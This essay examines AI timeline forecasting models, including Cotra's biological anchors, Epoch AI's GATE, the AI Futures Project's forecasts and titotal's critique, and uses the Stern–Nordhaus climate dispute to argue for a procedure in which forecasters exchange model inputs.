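Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote the best-known forecast of this kind in 2020, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. She estimated when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody had trained such a system, so she estimated the computation needed from six comparisons, or anchors, most of them with biology. The lowest assumes that training takes about as much computation as a human brain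 performs while a person grows up. The highest assumes as much as all animal brains have performed over evolution. With the algorithms of 2020, the median requirement was about 10^28 operations on the lowest anchor and 10^41 on the highest. At half a power of ten a year, that difference alone amounts to 26 years. Cotra weighted the anchors and arrived at a median date of about 2050.

Her report is now mainly of historical interest, and its biggest error was probably its estimate of how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. This was already slower than the rate in her main source, a study of image classifiers that found a halving every 16 months. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, later estimated a halving about every eight months for language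 models. Over ten years, halving every two years reduces the requirement 32-fold, while halving every eight months reduces it about 33,000-fold. Cotra also capped the total gain at between 100-fold and 100,000-fold, depending on the anchor, and progress at the faster rate would soon reach the cap on most anchors.

She moved her median to about 2040 in 2022. Transformative AI as she defines it has not arrived, so the original forecast can't strictly be wrong yet, but 2050 now looks far too late as a central estimate.

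Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, changed the inputs to Cotra's model early on. He recalls replacing each parameter in her spreadsheet with a value he thought more accurate and getting a median of about 2030. He admired the model itself, once comparing it to real climate models as opposed to simple extrapolation from past temperatures, and thought everyone should derive their timelines from some version of it. His main objection was that Cotra had put too little probability on low compute requirements.

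Kokotajlo and Cotra partly located their disagreement. They accepted the same equations, and their different inputs produced a gap of about 20 years. But Kokotajlo changed many inputs together, so his 2030 date doesn't show how much of the gap came from the compute requirement. He liked that someone who expects a shortage of training data to hold AI back can enter a larger compute requirement, but this also makes the model's results harder to interpret. The requirement then includes that person's view about data, much as an economist could have used ρ to express a view about scarce environmental goods.

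Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the biological anchors method, asked why, if the method can give 2030 as easily as 2050, its users don't admit that they start with an intuition and choose the parameters afterwards. Kokotajlo replied that, as far as he could tell, playing with the model had changed his intuitions. He agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe, and said he uses models partly to articulate and refine his own intuitions.

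Yudkowsky's question bears on whether exchanging parameters is worthwhile. A forecaster who picked the inputs to fit a date can lose an argument about one of them and adjust another to keep the date, so none of the inputs is a crux. Kokotajlo's record is some evidence that he does not do this, since he has moved his dates both earlier and later as he revised his models.

A later exchange went less well by this standard. In a written dialogue in November 2023, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who was then at Epoch AI, gave medians for when AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo said 4 years, Cotra 13 and Erdil 40. Much of the discussion was about the obstacles between chatbots and AI that could do whole jobs, which a compute-based model can represent only as a larger compute requirement. Erdil's colleague Matthew Barnett had worked on a better way to estimate that requirement.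 He still compared required and available compute, but based the requirement on how language models improve with scale instead of on brains. This gave forecasters better evidence to argue about, but the tenfold range in the dialogue seems to restate the participants' differences more than it explains them.

### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) calculates the growth of spending, which Cotra treated as an input. GATE stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, and its developers call it an integrated assessment model, the term climate economists use for DICE and PAGE. They wanted to explain AI development to economists and economics to AI researchers, and to give both groups something definite to argue about.

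In the model, society invests in chips, factories, data centres and research, which increases effective compute. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks that people now do, and supplies more "digital workers" for each task it can do. That raises output, some of which is reinvested in AI. Growth can therefore lead to more growth, though tasks that are hard to automate, the cost of building capacity quickly, and limits on energy can slow it down.

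GATE's users can change the compute needed for full automation, the returns to research, the limit on hardware efficiency, and how easily AI can substitute for human labour. They can also choose between two extreme assumptions, that workers replaced by AI move smoothly to the remaining tasks or that they leave the labour force for good. For each combination, the model calculates paths for output, consumption, investment and the share of tasks automated.

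GATE calculates how fast AI spending grows, so two people who disagree about that growth have to compare their assumptions about what makes investors spend more or less, such as the discount rate. The model finds the investment that a benevolent planner would choose to maximize the present value of consumption, using a framework that economists also trace to Ramsey. A planner who discounts the future more heavily invests less in chips and research today, so compute grows more slowly and automation comes later.

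Stern's way of choosing ρ and η is hard to defend for a forecast, since AI companies and their investors won't spend more just because of an ethical argument that all generations count equally. Anyone who uses GATE to predict a date needs discounting that matches how investors behave, which is the approach Nordhaus favored. Stern's parameter values make more sense for someone asking how much society ought to invest.

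ρ should matter much less here than it does for climate change, because the payoffs come sooner. A gain of £1 million in ten years is worth £870,000 today at 1.4% and £585,000 at 5.5%. The ratio is 1.5, compared with 53 over a century. But η could matter a great deal if AI makes people rich quickly. If consumption grew by 20% a year and the planner valued it as DICE does, a pound next year would be worth 83 pence today with Stern's values and 68 pence with Nordhaus's. Nearly all of the difference comes from η. After ten years of such growth, it would amount to a factor of seven.

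GATE has two optional additions that make the planner less perfect. In one, investors are uncertain how much compute automation needs and revise their beliefs as they see results. The other lets users reduce investment to allow for benefits of research that investors can't capture. *GATE* also lists several simplifications that are harder for users to change, including the absence of data as a separate input, a fixed set of tasks, and no productivity growth from anything except AI. Someone who thinks data is the bottleneck has the same problem in GATE as in Cotra's model.

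With GATE, Epoch AI has given economists and AI researchers a useful common set of inputs, but nobody seems to have used it yet to locate or narrow a particular dispute. There appears to be no published case in which two named forecasters exchanged their settings and found the source of their disagreement.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, provides a better test because its members run the same model with their own inputs and publish the results. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) combined previously separate forecasts of when AI would automate coding and how fast progress would be afterwards. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The new model put this milestone about three to five years later than the model behind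 *AI 2027*. Much of the change came from the group's lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could automate coding completely.

Not all the members moved by that much. In what is evidently his reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo put his own shift at only about two years, from 2027 to 2029, and explained that he and his colleague Eli Lifland preferred different settings. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

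At that point the model estimated the compute needed for an Automated Coder from time horizons, which the nonprofit evaluator METR measures. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a human. This method had two serious weaknesses. Nobody knew what time horizon a system would need to be an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would be enough. People also disagreed about how sharply the growth of time horizons would accelerate, which could change the predicted date enormously.

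Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) responded in August with *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which added two other ways to set the requirement. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Locating the disagreement helped because once the forecasters knew that the dates depended heavily on one badly measured input, they could look for a substitute that was easier to measure or judge.

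Their simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling every 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. Changing one input at a time shows how much each matters:

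| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Wait from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Uplift of 32 needed | 25 months | September 2028 |

The uplift needed, a major problem when the method used time horizons, now matters least. The doubling time matters more, and the evidence for it was weak. Surveys of staff at the AI company Anthropic put coding uplift at 1.25 and then, seven months later, at 4, which implies a doubling about every two months. Lifland and his co-authors lengthened that to 3.5 months because Anthropic's newest model was above the long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly because researchers he respects thought the growth was slower.

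### Three authors and one model

The authors' final forecasts for the Automated Coder in August still differed:

| | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts are about two years apart, but their 90th-percentile dates are 40 years apart. Comparing only the medians would miss most of their disagreement.

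Some of the differences are in inputs, such as the model's parameter for how quickly AI gains research taste, roughly the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. Kokotajlo set it at 3 and Halstead at about 2.7. Lifland raised his value from 2.1 to 2.3 because of a new evaluation. The parameter mainly affects how fast AI improves after it has automated coding.

Lifland, Halstead and Kokotajlo adjusted the model's results by hand, and exchanging parameters can't reveal those adjustments. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland moved his dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes and data shortages. Halstead thought the model too confident and cut its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. Kokotajlo mostly kept the model's answer and moved it one month earlier. Lifland would still have doubted the model if he had run it with all of Kokotajlo's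 inputs, because the two disagree partly about how much to trust a model they built together.

They had not always been forecasting the same thing, either. Earlier documents implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but some authors had explicitly assumed there would be none. In August they agreed to forecast how soon each milestone could arrive if developers went as fast as is technically feasible. Exchanging parameters would not have exposed the confusion, because it was about what the output meant.

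Kokotajlo was struck that all three ways of setting the requirement gave him nearly the same date, although he had guessed the inputs without working out the results. This agreement deserves only modest weight because one person made all the guesses. The authors acknowledged that they might have favoured their existing views without realizing it, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he chose his uplift inputs. Yudkowsky's complaint about intuition therefore still has some force, though the authors tried to guard against the problem and reported where they had failed.

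### The update of November 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, led people to revise their AI timelines. METR had unusually deep access to the company and estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

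Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. The group now forecasts a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

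They got this result by drawing the model's inputs from the same distributions as before and keeping only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. Those runs have a median date of February 2027. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2 times in May 2026 gives later dates, because it rules out many of the runs with the fastest growth. Simpler extrapolations, most of which leave out any further speedup from automation, give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

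Filtering changes the inputs indirectly, because the surviving runs tend to have high research taste and other aggressive settings. It works well when the model's equations are right and only the inputs are uncertain. But when hardly any runs match what happened, the survivors may match for the wrong reasons, and the equations may be at fault. The forecasters considered changes to both the parameters and the model, but reached no firm conclusion about which input or equation made their forecast wrong.

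Their own disagreement did narrow, at least about the Superhuman AI Researcher, because a new measurement surprised all of them. This happened without any exchange of parameters. They still disagree about what comes next. Their estimates of the chance that an AI will beat top human experts at virtually every task before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

### An exchange over one input

METR's estimate also led to the clearest exchange over parameters in AI forecasting so far. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from the doubling of overall progress. Capability depends on algorithms and training compute, so if only algorithms speed up, they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to produce that doubling. To allow for uncertainty about METR's estimate, she used 2 to 3 times. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and compute for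 experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so AI must be speeding up researchers by about 4 to 9 times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when progress is fast, which led her to a rough figure of 10, compared with the figure of about 12 reported by Anthropic's staff.

Karthik Tadepalli first endorsed a similar calculation, which used a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. In that model, a labour speedup of 7 times makes overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. Tadepalli's *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) kept the model but changed the labour input. A speedup of 7 times implies that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI, which he did not believe. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about such trades, their median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount to keep the latest AI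 instead of an older model. He converted this into a labour speedup of 1.3 times, which makes overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

The two results, 1.6 and about 1.1, come from the same equations with a different value for one input, and the disagreement is largely about how to measure that input. Anthropic's figure came from informal emoji polls of its staff. OpenAI's survey used a question about concrete sacrifices, which is probably better, but it concerned a different company and compared new AI with older AI, so it leaves out the help the older model already gave. Asking Anthropic's researchers how many colleagues they would trade for all of their AI tools would do more to resolve the disagreement than more forecasts would.

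Tadepalli also thinks Anthropic gave its researchers more compute for experiments. Greenblatt's model implies that doubling this compute relative to trend would make progress 1.24 times as fast. Multiplying that by 1.11 for labour gives roughly 1.4. This is within METR's range but well below its central estimate of 2, so the two changes do not fully explain the speedup unless METR's estimate is too high. Tadepalli expects the true labour speedup was somewhat above 1.3.

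Agreement about the labour speedup would not settle what Tadepalli considers the main crux, which is whether a superhuman AI researcher would lead fairly directly to AI that outperforms experts in every field. The AI Futures Project expects that it would. Many people with longer timelines think that progress outside AI research will depend on slower things, such as collecting data about the world. METR measured progress at an AI company, so its report gives those people little reason to change their minds about that step, and nobody has yet narrowed the disagreement.

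Other forecasters have expressed their differences mostly as new dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, while the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%. He also thinks people should have shortened their timelines months before METR's report. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, another forecaster placed his medians for different milestones near Kokotajlo's or Lifland's, then decided after looking more closely that he had described his own views inaccurately. A reader asked him for his median value for every adjustable parameter in the model. Those values would have shown where he disagreed with Kokotajlo and Lifland, and whether his dates followed from his inputs.

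## What carries over from climate models to AI forecasting

Anyone who cites Stern and Nordhaus as a reason to argue about AI timelines with shared models is relying on a precedent. Nobody seems to have published that argument at length. Spelled out, it has three premises:

1. The two disputes are alike in form, with people on each side putting different inputs into models that have nearly the same equations.
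2. Exchanging inputs located the climate dispute.
3. Locating it was useful.

If these hold, exchanging inputs should also help people who disagree about when transformative AI will arrive.

The climate record supports only a weaker version of the claims about finding the source of a disagreement. Swapping inputs between the models explained the gap in carbon prices but not the gap in when emissions should end, and it did not reveal mistakes that both sides had made. Knowing the source of the gap then helped research more than policy. Whether even this limited benefit carries over to AI forecasting depends on how similar the two disputes are, and their differences help AI forecasters in some ways and hurt them in others.

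### Facts, values and dates

Stern and Nordhaus could not settle their dispute over ρ with measurements, because they disagreed about what would make a value of ρ right. Most inputs to an AI timeline model are matters of fact, such as how fast spending on chips will grow. If two forecasters trace their disagreement to one of these inputs, they can look for better data. Identifying the source of a disagreement should therefore be more useful in AI forecasting than it was in climate economics.

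*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2025) gives an example of two forecasters arguing about a specific number. Kokotajlo strongly disagreed with a forecast by Ted Sanders of OpenAI. Going through the details, he found that Sanders's median estimate of the computation needed to run transformative AI was 8 to 10 orders of magnitude above what GPT-4 needed. Kokotajlo said he thought this was far too high, and the two had what he calls a productive exchange. He doesn't report whether either of them changed his forecast.

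Some factual inputs to a forecast cannot be measured before the forecast is needed. One input to Epoch AI's GATE model is the amount of computation required to automate every task people do, which nobody can observe until those tasks have been automated. The economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025) say in their podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* that the model accepts any value from 10^27 to 10^41 operations.

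Other inputs to AI forecasts are much easier to check than the Stern Review's estimates of damage centuries from now. Cotra's 2020 model and Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of it both put growth in effective compute at about 3.6-fold a year. By 2025, John Crox could compare that figure with Epoch AI's data, which showed growth of 10.7-fold a year.

Checking a forecast's inputs is a better test than checking its date. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Cotra's report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. If it arrives in 2030, her distribution will look bad, but she will have given that outcome some probability. By then it will be too late for anyone who planned around 2052 to change their plans. Crox's comparison showed years earlier that something was wrong.

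The two kinds of model also produce different outputs. DICE calculates a policy, so changing ρ changes the recommended emissions cuts, whereas most timeline models calculate only a date. Two forecasters whose dates converge after they exchange inputs may therefore still disagree about what anyone should do.

### When a forecast becomes a decision

Deciding how much delay or risk to accept on the basis of a forecast again requires ethical judgment. Suppose that advanced AI would permanently raise everyone's welfare by half, and that waiting a year to build it would slightly reduce the chance that it kills everyone. Waiting would give up half a year of welfare at today's level. If welfare stays constant after AI arrives, the whole future is worth 1.5/ρ years of today's welfare, which is 1,500 years with Stern's ρ of 0.1% and 100 years with Nordhaus's 1.5%.

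With Stern's ρ, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.5 ÷ 1,500, or about 1 in 3,000. With Nordhaus's, it has to lower the risk by more than 1 in 200. (This ignores the extra year of life that a delay gives people whom the AI would have killed anyway.) Two people who agree about when AI will arrive and how much safer a delay would make it can therefore still set thresholds 15 times apart. Running each other's timeline models would not show them why, because the difference comes from ρ.

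They might also disagree about whose welfare counts most. Some people who are ill now could die because a delay held back better medicine, while most of the people the delay protects have not been born. Economists spent years on a similar question about climate change without settling it, and better AI forecasts won't settle this one either.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Alexander's defence

Some of the best-known critics of AI timeline models reject the equations, so they have no reason to propose better inputs.

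Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, attacked Cotra's biological anchors through a series of imagined conversations, beginning in 1988 with Hans Moravec, who projected human-level AI for 2010. Yudkowsky argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the other. He also expected researchers to find a new approach before the existing one reached the amount of computation Cotra estimated it would need. He thought her date was too late, but he objected to the method whatever date it produced.

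The blogger Scott Alexander partly defends Cotra in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He accepts that her date now looks about 20 years too late, but he mainly blames her estimate of algorithmic progress. She and Davidson put it at about 30% a year, while the measured figure was 200%.

A rough calculation supports him. Alexander estimates that transformative AI was about 12 powers of ten away in 2020. Covering that distance takes 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and 12 years at 10.7-fold, while correcting only the figure for algorithms gives 13 years. Crox's more careful correction of Davidson's model gives 2030. Some of the anchors are strange, and the evolutionary one consists almost entirely of computation by nematode worms, but Alexander reports that using only the comparison with a human brain barely changes the result.

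Alexander's defence is persuasive about why the model gave the 2050s. It is weaker evidence that the equations are right, because 2030, the date many forecasters now give for transformative AI, is still a prediction. Alexander also gives Yudkowsky some credit. Yudkowsky had reasoned that AI would come early if deep learning produced results quickly or if somebody found something better. In Alexander's view, no new approach has replaced deep learning, but deep learning has produced results quickly so far.

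Cotra and Davidson agreed on the growth rate, so exchanging inputs would not have revealed that it was wrong. Davidson's main addition was that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. An exchange would have shown only that this addition caused the ten-year gap. Correcting the growth rate then moved Davidson's date by about 13 more years. Economists had the same problem with the damage functions in DICE and PAGE.

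Cotra had given a clue in her report, where she wrote that she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress of her model's four main components. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist noticed this around 2022 but treated it as a side issue and concentrated on her assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper.

### An infinite time horizon

The most detailed attack on the equations behind *AI 2027* came from a computational physicist, titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. One of the forecasters' two methods extrapolated METR's time horizons. They gave about 40% probability to a curve on which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. An endless series of doublings then takes only

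4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, wherever it starts. On this curve, it grows from the forecasters' starting point of 15 minutes to a month of work in about 28 months. Starting a million times lower, at about a thousandth of a second, adds only 15 months. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the lower start would add seven and a half years.

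The forecasters drew most inputs from ranges but fixed the 15 minutes and the 10%, though Lifland later gave the 10% a range too. According to titotal, they also had little evidence for that kind of curve. To show how loosely the data constrained the forecast, titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 measurements. Both curves fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one had become infinite and the other had reached a few months.

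Users could turn off the disputed curve, and in *The practical value of flawed models* (2025), a reader who had experimented with the code recalls setting the curve's probability to about zero. But titotal pointed out that the supposedly exponential alternative also accelerates, because a separate equation lets AI speed up research. Users who turned off the curve would still have had that equation, possibly without knowing it.

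Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded several mistakes and paid titotal $500 for finding them. Fixing all the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had identified, plus a few smaller ones, moved Lifland's median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. One bug accounted for nine months of that shift. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

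Lifland and Kokotajlo kept the faster-than-exponential curve and said they should have given it more weight. They measure a task by how long people take to do it, so an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon. They argued that it can reach that point in finite time only if the horizon grows faster than exponentially. They also noticed that critics often used "time horizon" to mean how hard a task is in itself. In that sense an infinite horizon is impossible, because there will always be harder tasks. Exchanging inputs would not have exposed this confusion, because the two sides were using the same term for different things.

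Their argument is reasonable, and it implies that growth must accelerate at some point if AI is going to surpass people at everything. But it doesn't imply that the acceleration had started by 2025 or that each doubling takes 10% less time, and the forecast date depends on both assumptions.

### The comparison with climate

The comparison with climate science came up in an online discussion of the same model. One critic, evidently Johnson, asked readers to imagine climate researchers predicting that carbon's effect on the environment would suddenly grow at least twofold, perhaps infinitely, in 2028 because of what might be happening on Jupiter. He objected that the forecasters had justified the curve by analogy with people, who learn very differently from language models. Lifland, who said he was far from an expert, replied that well-grounded models are much easier to build for climate than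 for AI, and that even in climate science people seemed to disagree about inputs for qualitative reasons.

Lifland was right about the physics of climate, but the Stern–Nordhaus dispute was about its economics, which had far less data behind it. Nobody had the observations to choose between Nordhaus's and Weitzman's damage functions at high temperatures, just as nobody could use METR's data to choose between titotal's two curves. Climate economists lacked the solid foundations that Lifland and titotal both seem to have imagined, but they had decades in which other people could examine their equations, which is a better reason for calling climate the easier case.

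Johnson's other complaint would have applied to climate economics too. He thought the accelerating curve and the research speedup together determined the forecast, so the modellers should have said so prominently and shown the results without them. Lifland agreed that more tests of this kind would have been better but thought they would have taken much longer and left the conclusion about the same. The later move from August 2027 to November 2029 suggests he underestimated their value.

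### What happens after AI arrives

Timeline models stop when AI reaches some level of ability. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think the more important delays come afterwards. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend mainly on how fast people and organizations change. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless researchers and regulators find better ways to test drugs. This view builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compared AI to electricity and the internet.

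In principle, all three could accept Kokotajlo's date for a superhuman coder and still expect most people's lives to change much later than he does. Timeline models have many inputs for how capable AI will become and hardly any for how long hospitals, courts and firms will take to use it.

They also disagree with many forecasters about capability, which is easier to test. They see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks whose answers a computer can check and how well it does on open-ended tasks. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by AI agents. They still take the automation of AI research seriously and plan to repeat the tests with newer models. If reviewers start accepting the papers, that should count against their view of capability but not their view of hospitals.

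The main reply to Kapoor and colleagues is that AI good enough to replace the best researchers might also be good enough to run trials, retrain staff and redesign organizations. They think people who expect this often ignore the obstacles, which is fair, but they don't estimate how long the obstacles will last. Without such an estimate, it's hard to tell whether they disagree with the AI Futures Project by five years or fifty.

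GATE does try to include the economy, and its default settings gave world economic growth of 23% in 2027. Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of this at about one in a thousand, partly because of housing, clinical trials and the many people who still do manual work that AI alone can't speed up. Kapoor and colleagues make much the same objection, but without a number or a date.

### A procedure and a trial run

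The problems that economists ran into suggest how AI forecasters should use shared models:

1. Put each side's inputs into the other side's model.
2. Compare other outputs as well as the date.
3. Change the inputs in more than one order.
4. Repeat the exchange in a model with different equations.
5. Ask both sides what matters to them that the model leaves out.
6. Write down what evidence would change each side's value for each input, before anyone has seen the evidence.

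The time-horizon method makes a good trial because the arithmetic is easy. On one side are the values behind *AI 2027*, with a first doubling of 4.5 months and each later one 10% shorter. On the other is METR's long-run trend of a doubling every 7 months. Both start from 15 minutes in early 2025. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of 10 years, and his co-forecaster thought 1.5 months would be enough. Counting 167 working hours to a month, these are about 16 and 10 doublings away. Leaving out any research speedup, the wait in months is:

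| | 1.5 months needed | 10 years needed |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling 4.5 months, then 10% shorter each time (*AI 2027*) | 29 | 37 |
| Every doubling 4.5 months | 45 | 73 |
| First doubling 7 months, then 10% shorter each time | 46 | 57 |
| Every doubling 7 months (long-run trend) | 70 | 114 |

The length of the first doubling and the shortening of later ones explain about equal parts of the gap if a superhuman coder needs a horizon of 1.5 months, but the shortening explains more of it if the coder needs a horizon of 10 years. If we start from the *AI 2027* values, removing the shortening adds 36 of the gap's 77 months if we do it first, and 57 if we do it after changing the first doubling.

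Raising the required horizon from 1.5 months to 10 years adds 8 months to the *AI 2027* forecast and 44 months to the forecast from the long-run trend. Someone who expects doublings to keep getting shorter therefore has little reason to argue about the horizon, but it could easily change the conclusions of someone who expects a steady pace.

The time horizon after one year depends more on the length of the first doubling than on whether later doublings get shorter, while the reverse is true of the date. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon after one year is 1.9 hours if later doublings get shorter and 1.6 hours if they don't, a difference that measurement noise could easily hide. With a first doubling of 7 months, it is under an hour either way. After a year, the data would therefore show which side was right about the first doubling, long before they showed whether doublings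 were getting shorter. Yet the shortening changes the date by up to three years, even with a first doubling of 4.5 months.

The forecasters could use two models with different equations. One is titotal's alternative curve, which accelerates without ever becoming infinite and reaches the lower requirement in mid-2029 and the higher one in mid-2031. The other is the AI Futures Project's newer coding-uplift method, which doesn't use time horizons. If two people still disagreed by the same amount in both models, the source of their disagreement would probably be more general than the shape of one curve.

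If asked what is missing, titotal would presumably mention the supply of data, regulation, investment and the number of talented researchers, which all appear in the critique. The *AI 2027* side could then ask which of these would delay AI and by how much. Both sides could also agree in advance on what to watch. METR's next few measurements bear on the current doubling time. It is harder to test whether doublings would get shorter without a research speedup, because a speedup would also shorten them. METR's finding that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic is good evidence for the speedup, but not for any shortening that would happen without it.

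This takes an afternoon, and it would have told both sides in 2025 that arguing about the starting point was a waste of time.

### What the procedure costs

The most obvious drawback is false precision. According to titotal, people have made life decisions based on *AI 2027*. A widely shared graph of its supposed prediction didn't come from the model, and Lifland later agreed that it was not representative. In the discussion with Johnson, another participant argued that a forecaster who can't say why a median should be 40 rather than 50 ought to report the whole range. That seems right, and the procedure allows it.

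However, refusing to forecast still commits people to assumptions about the future. Lifland's example is someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot now and pays off over a career. A person who ignores AI in this decision because its future is too uncertain is in effect betting that it won't change legal work soon. Lifland thinks a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. This is plausible as long as people remember how flawed the model is, but titotal worries that they don't.

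Forecasters can also choose inputs to fit a date they already believe. The other method behind *AI 2027* began by fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, to estimate when AI would match the best people on it. But titotal found that the simulation used each forecaster's own estimate of that date instead. The curve gave an 80% probability that the date would fall between early 2026 and early 2027, while one forecaster's range began in August 2025. Lifland explained that the curve had informed the forecasters' estimates. Even so, nothing in the simulation would have changed if a critic had shown that the curve was wrong. Writing down in advance what would change each input makes it harder to choose inputs to fit a date, but doesn't prevent it.

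Exchanging inputs misrepresents or leaves out people whose views the model can't express, and this problem is the hardest to see. Benzell and Fradkin tried the most pessimistic settings that GATE would accept and still got economic growth of about 10% a year by 2030. Someone who expects no takeoff can't enter that view, so they would be recorded as a slightly cautious believer in a takeoff. titotal, who declined to offer an alternative forecast because it would also be shaky, would not appear in the comparison at all.
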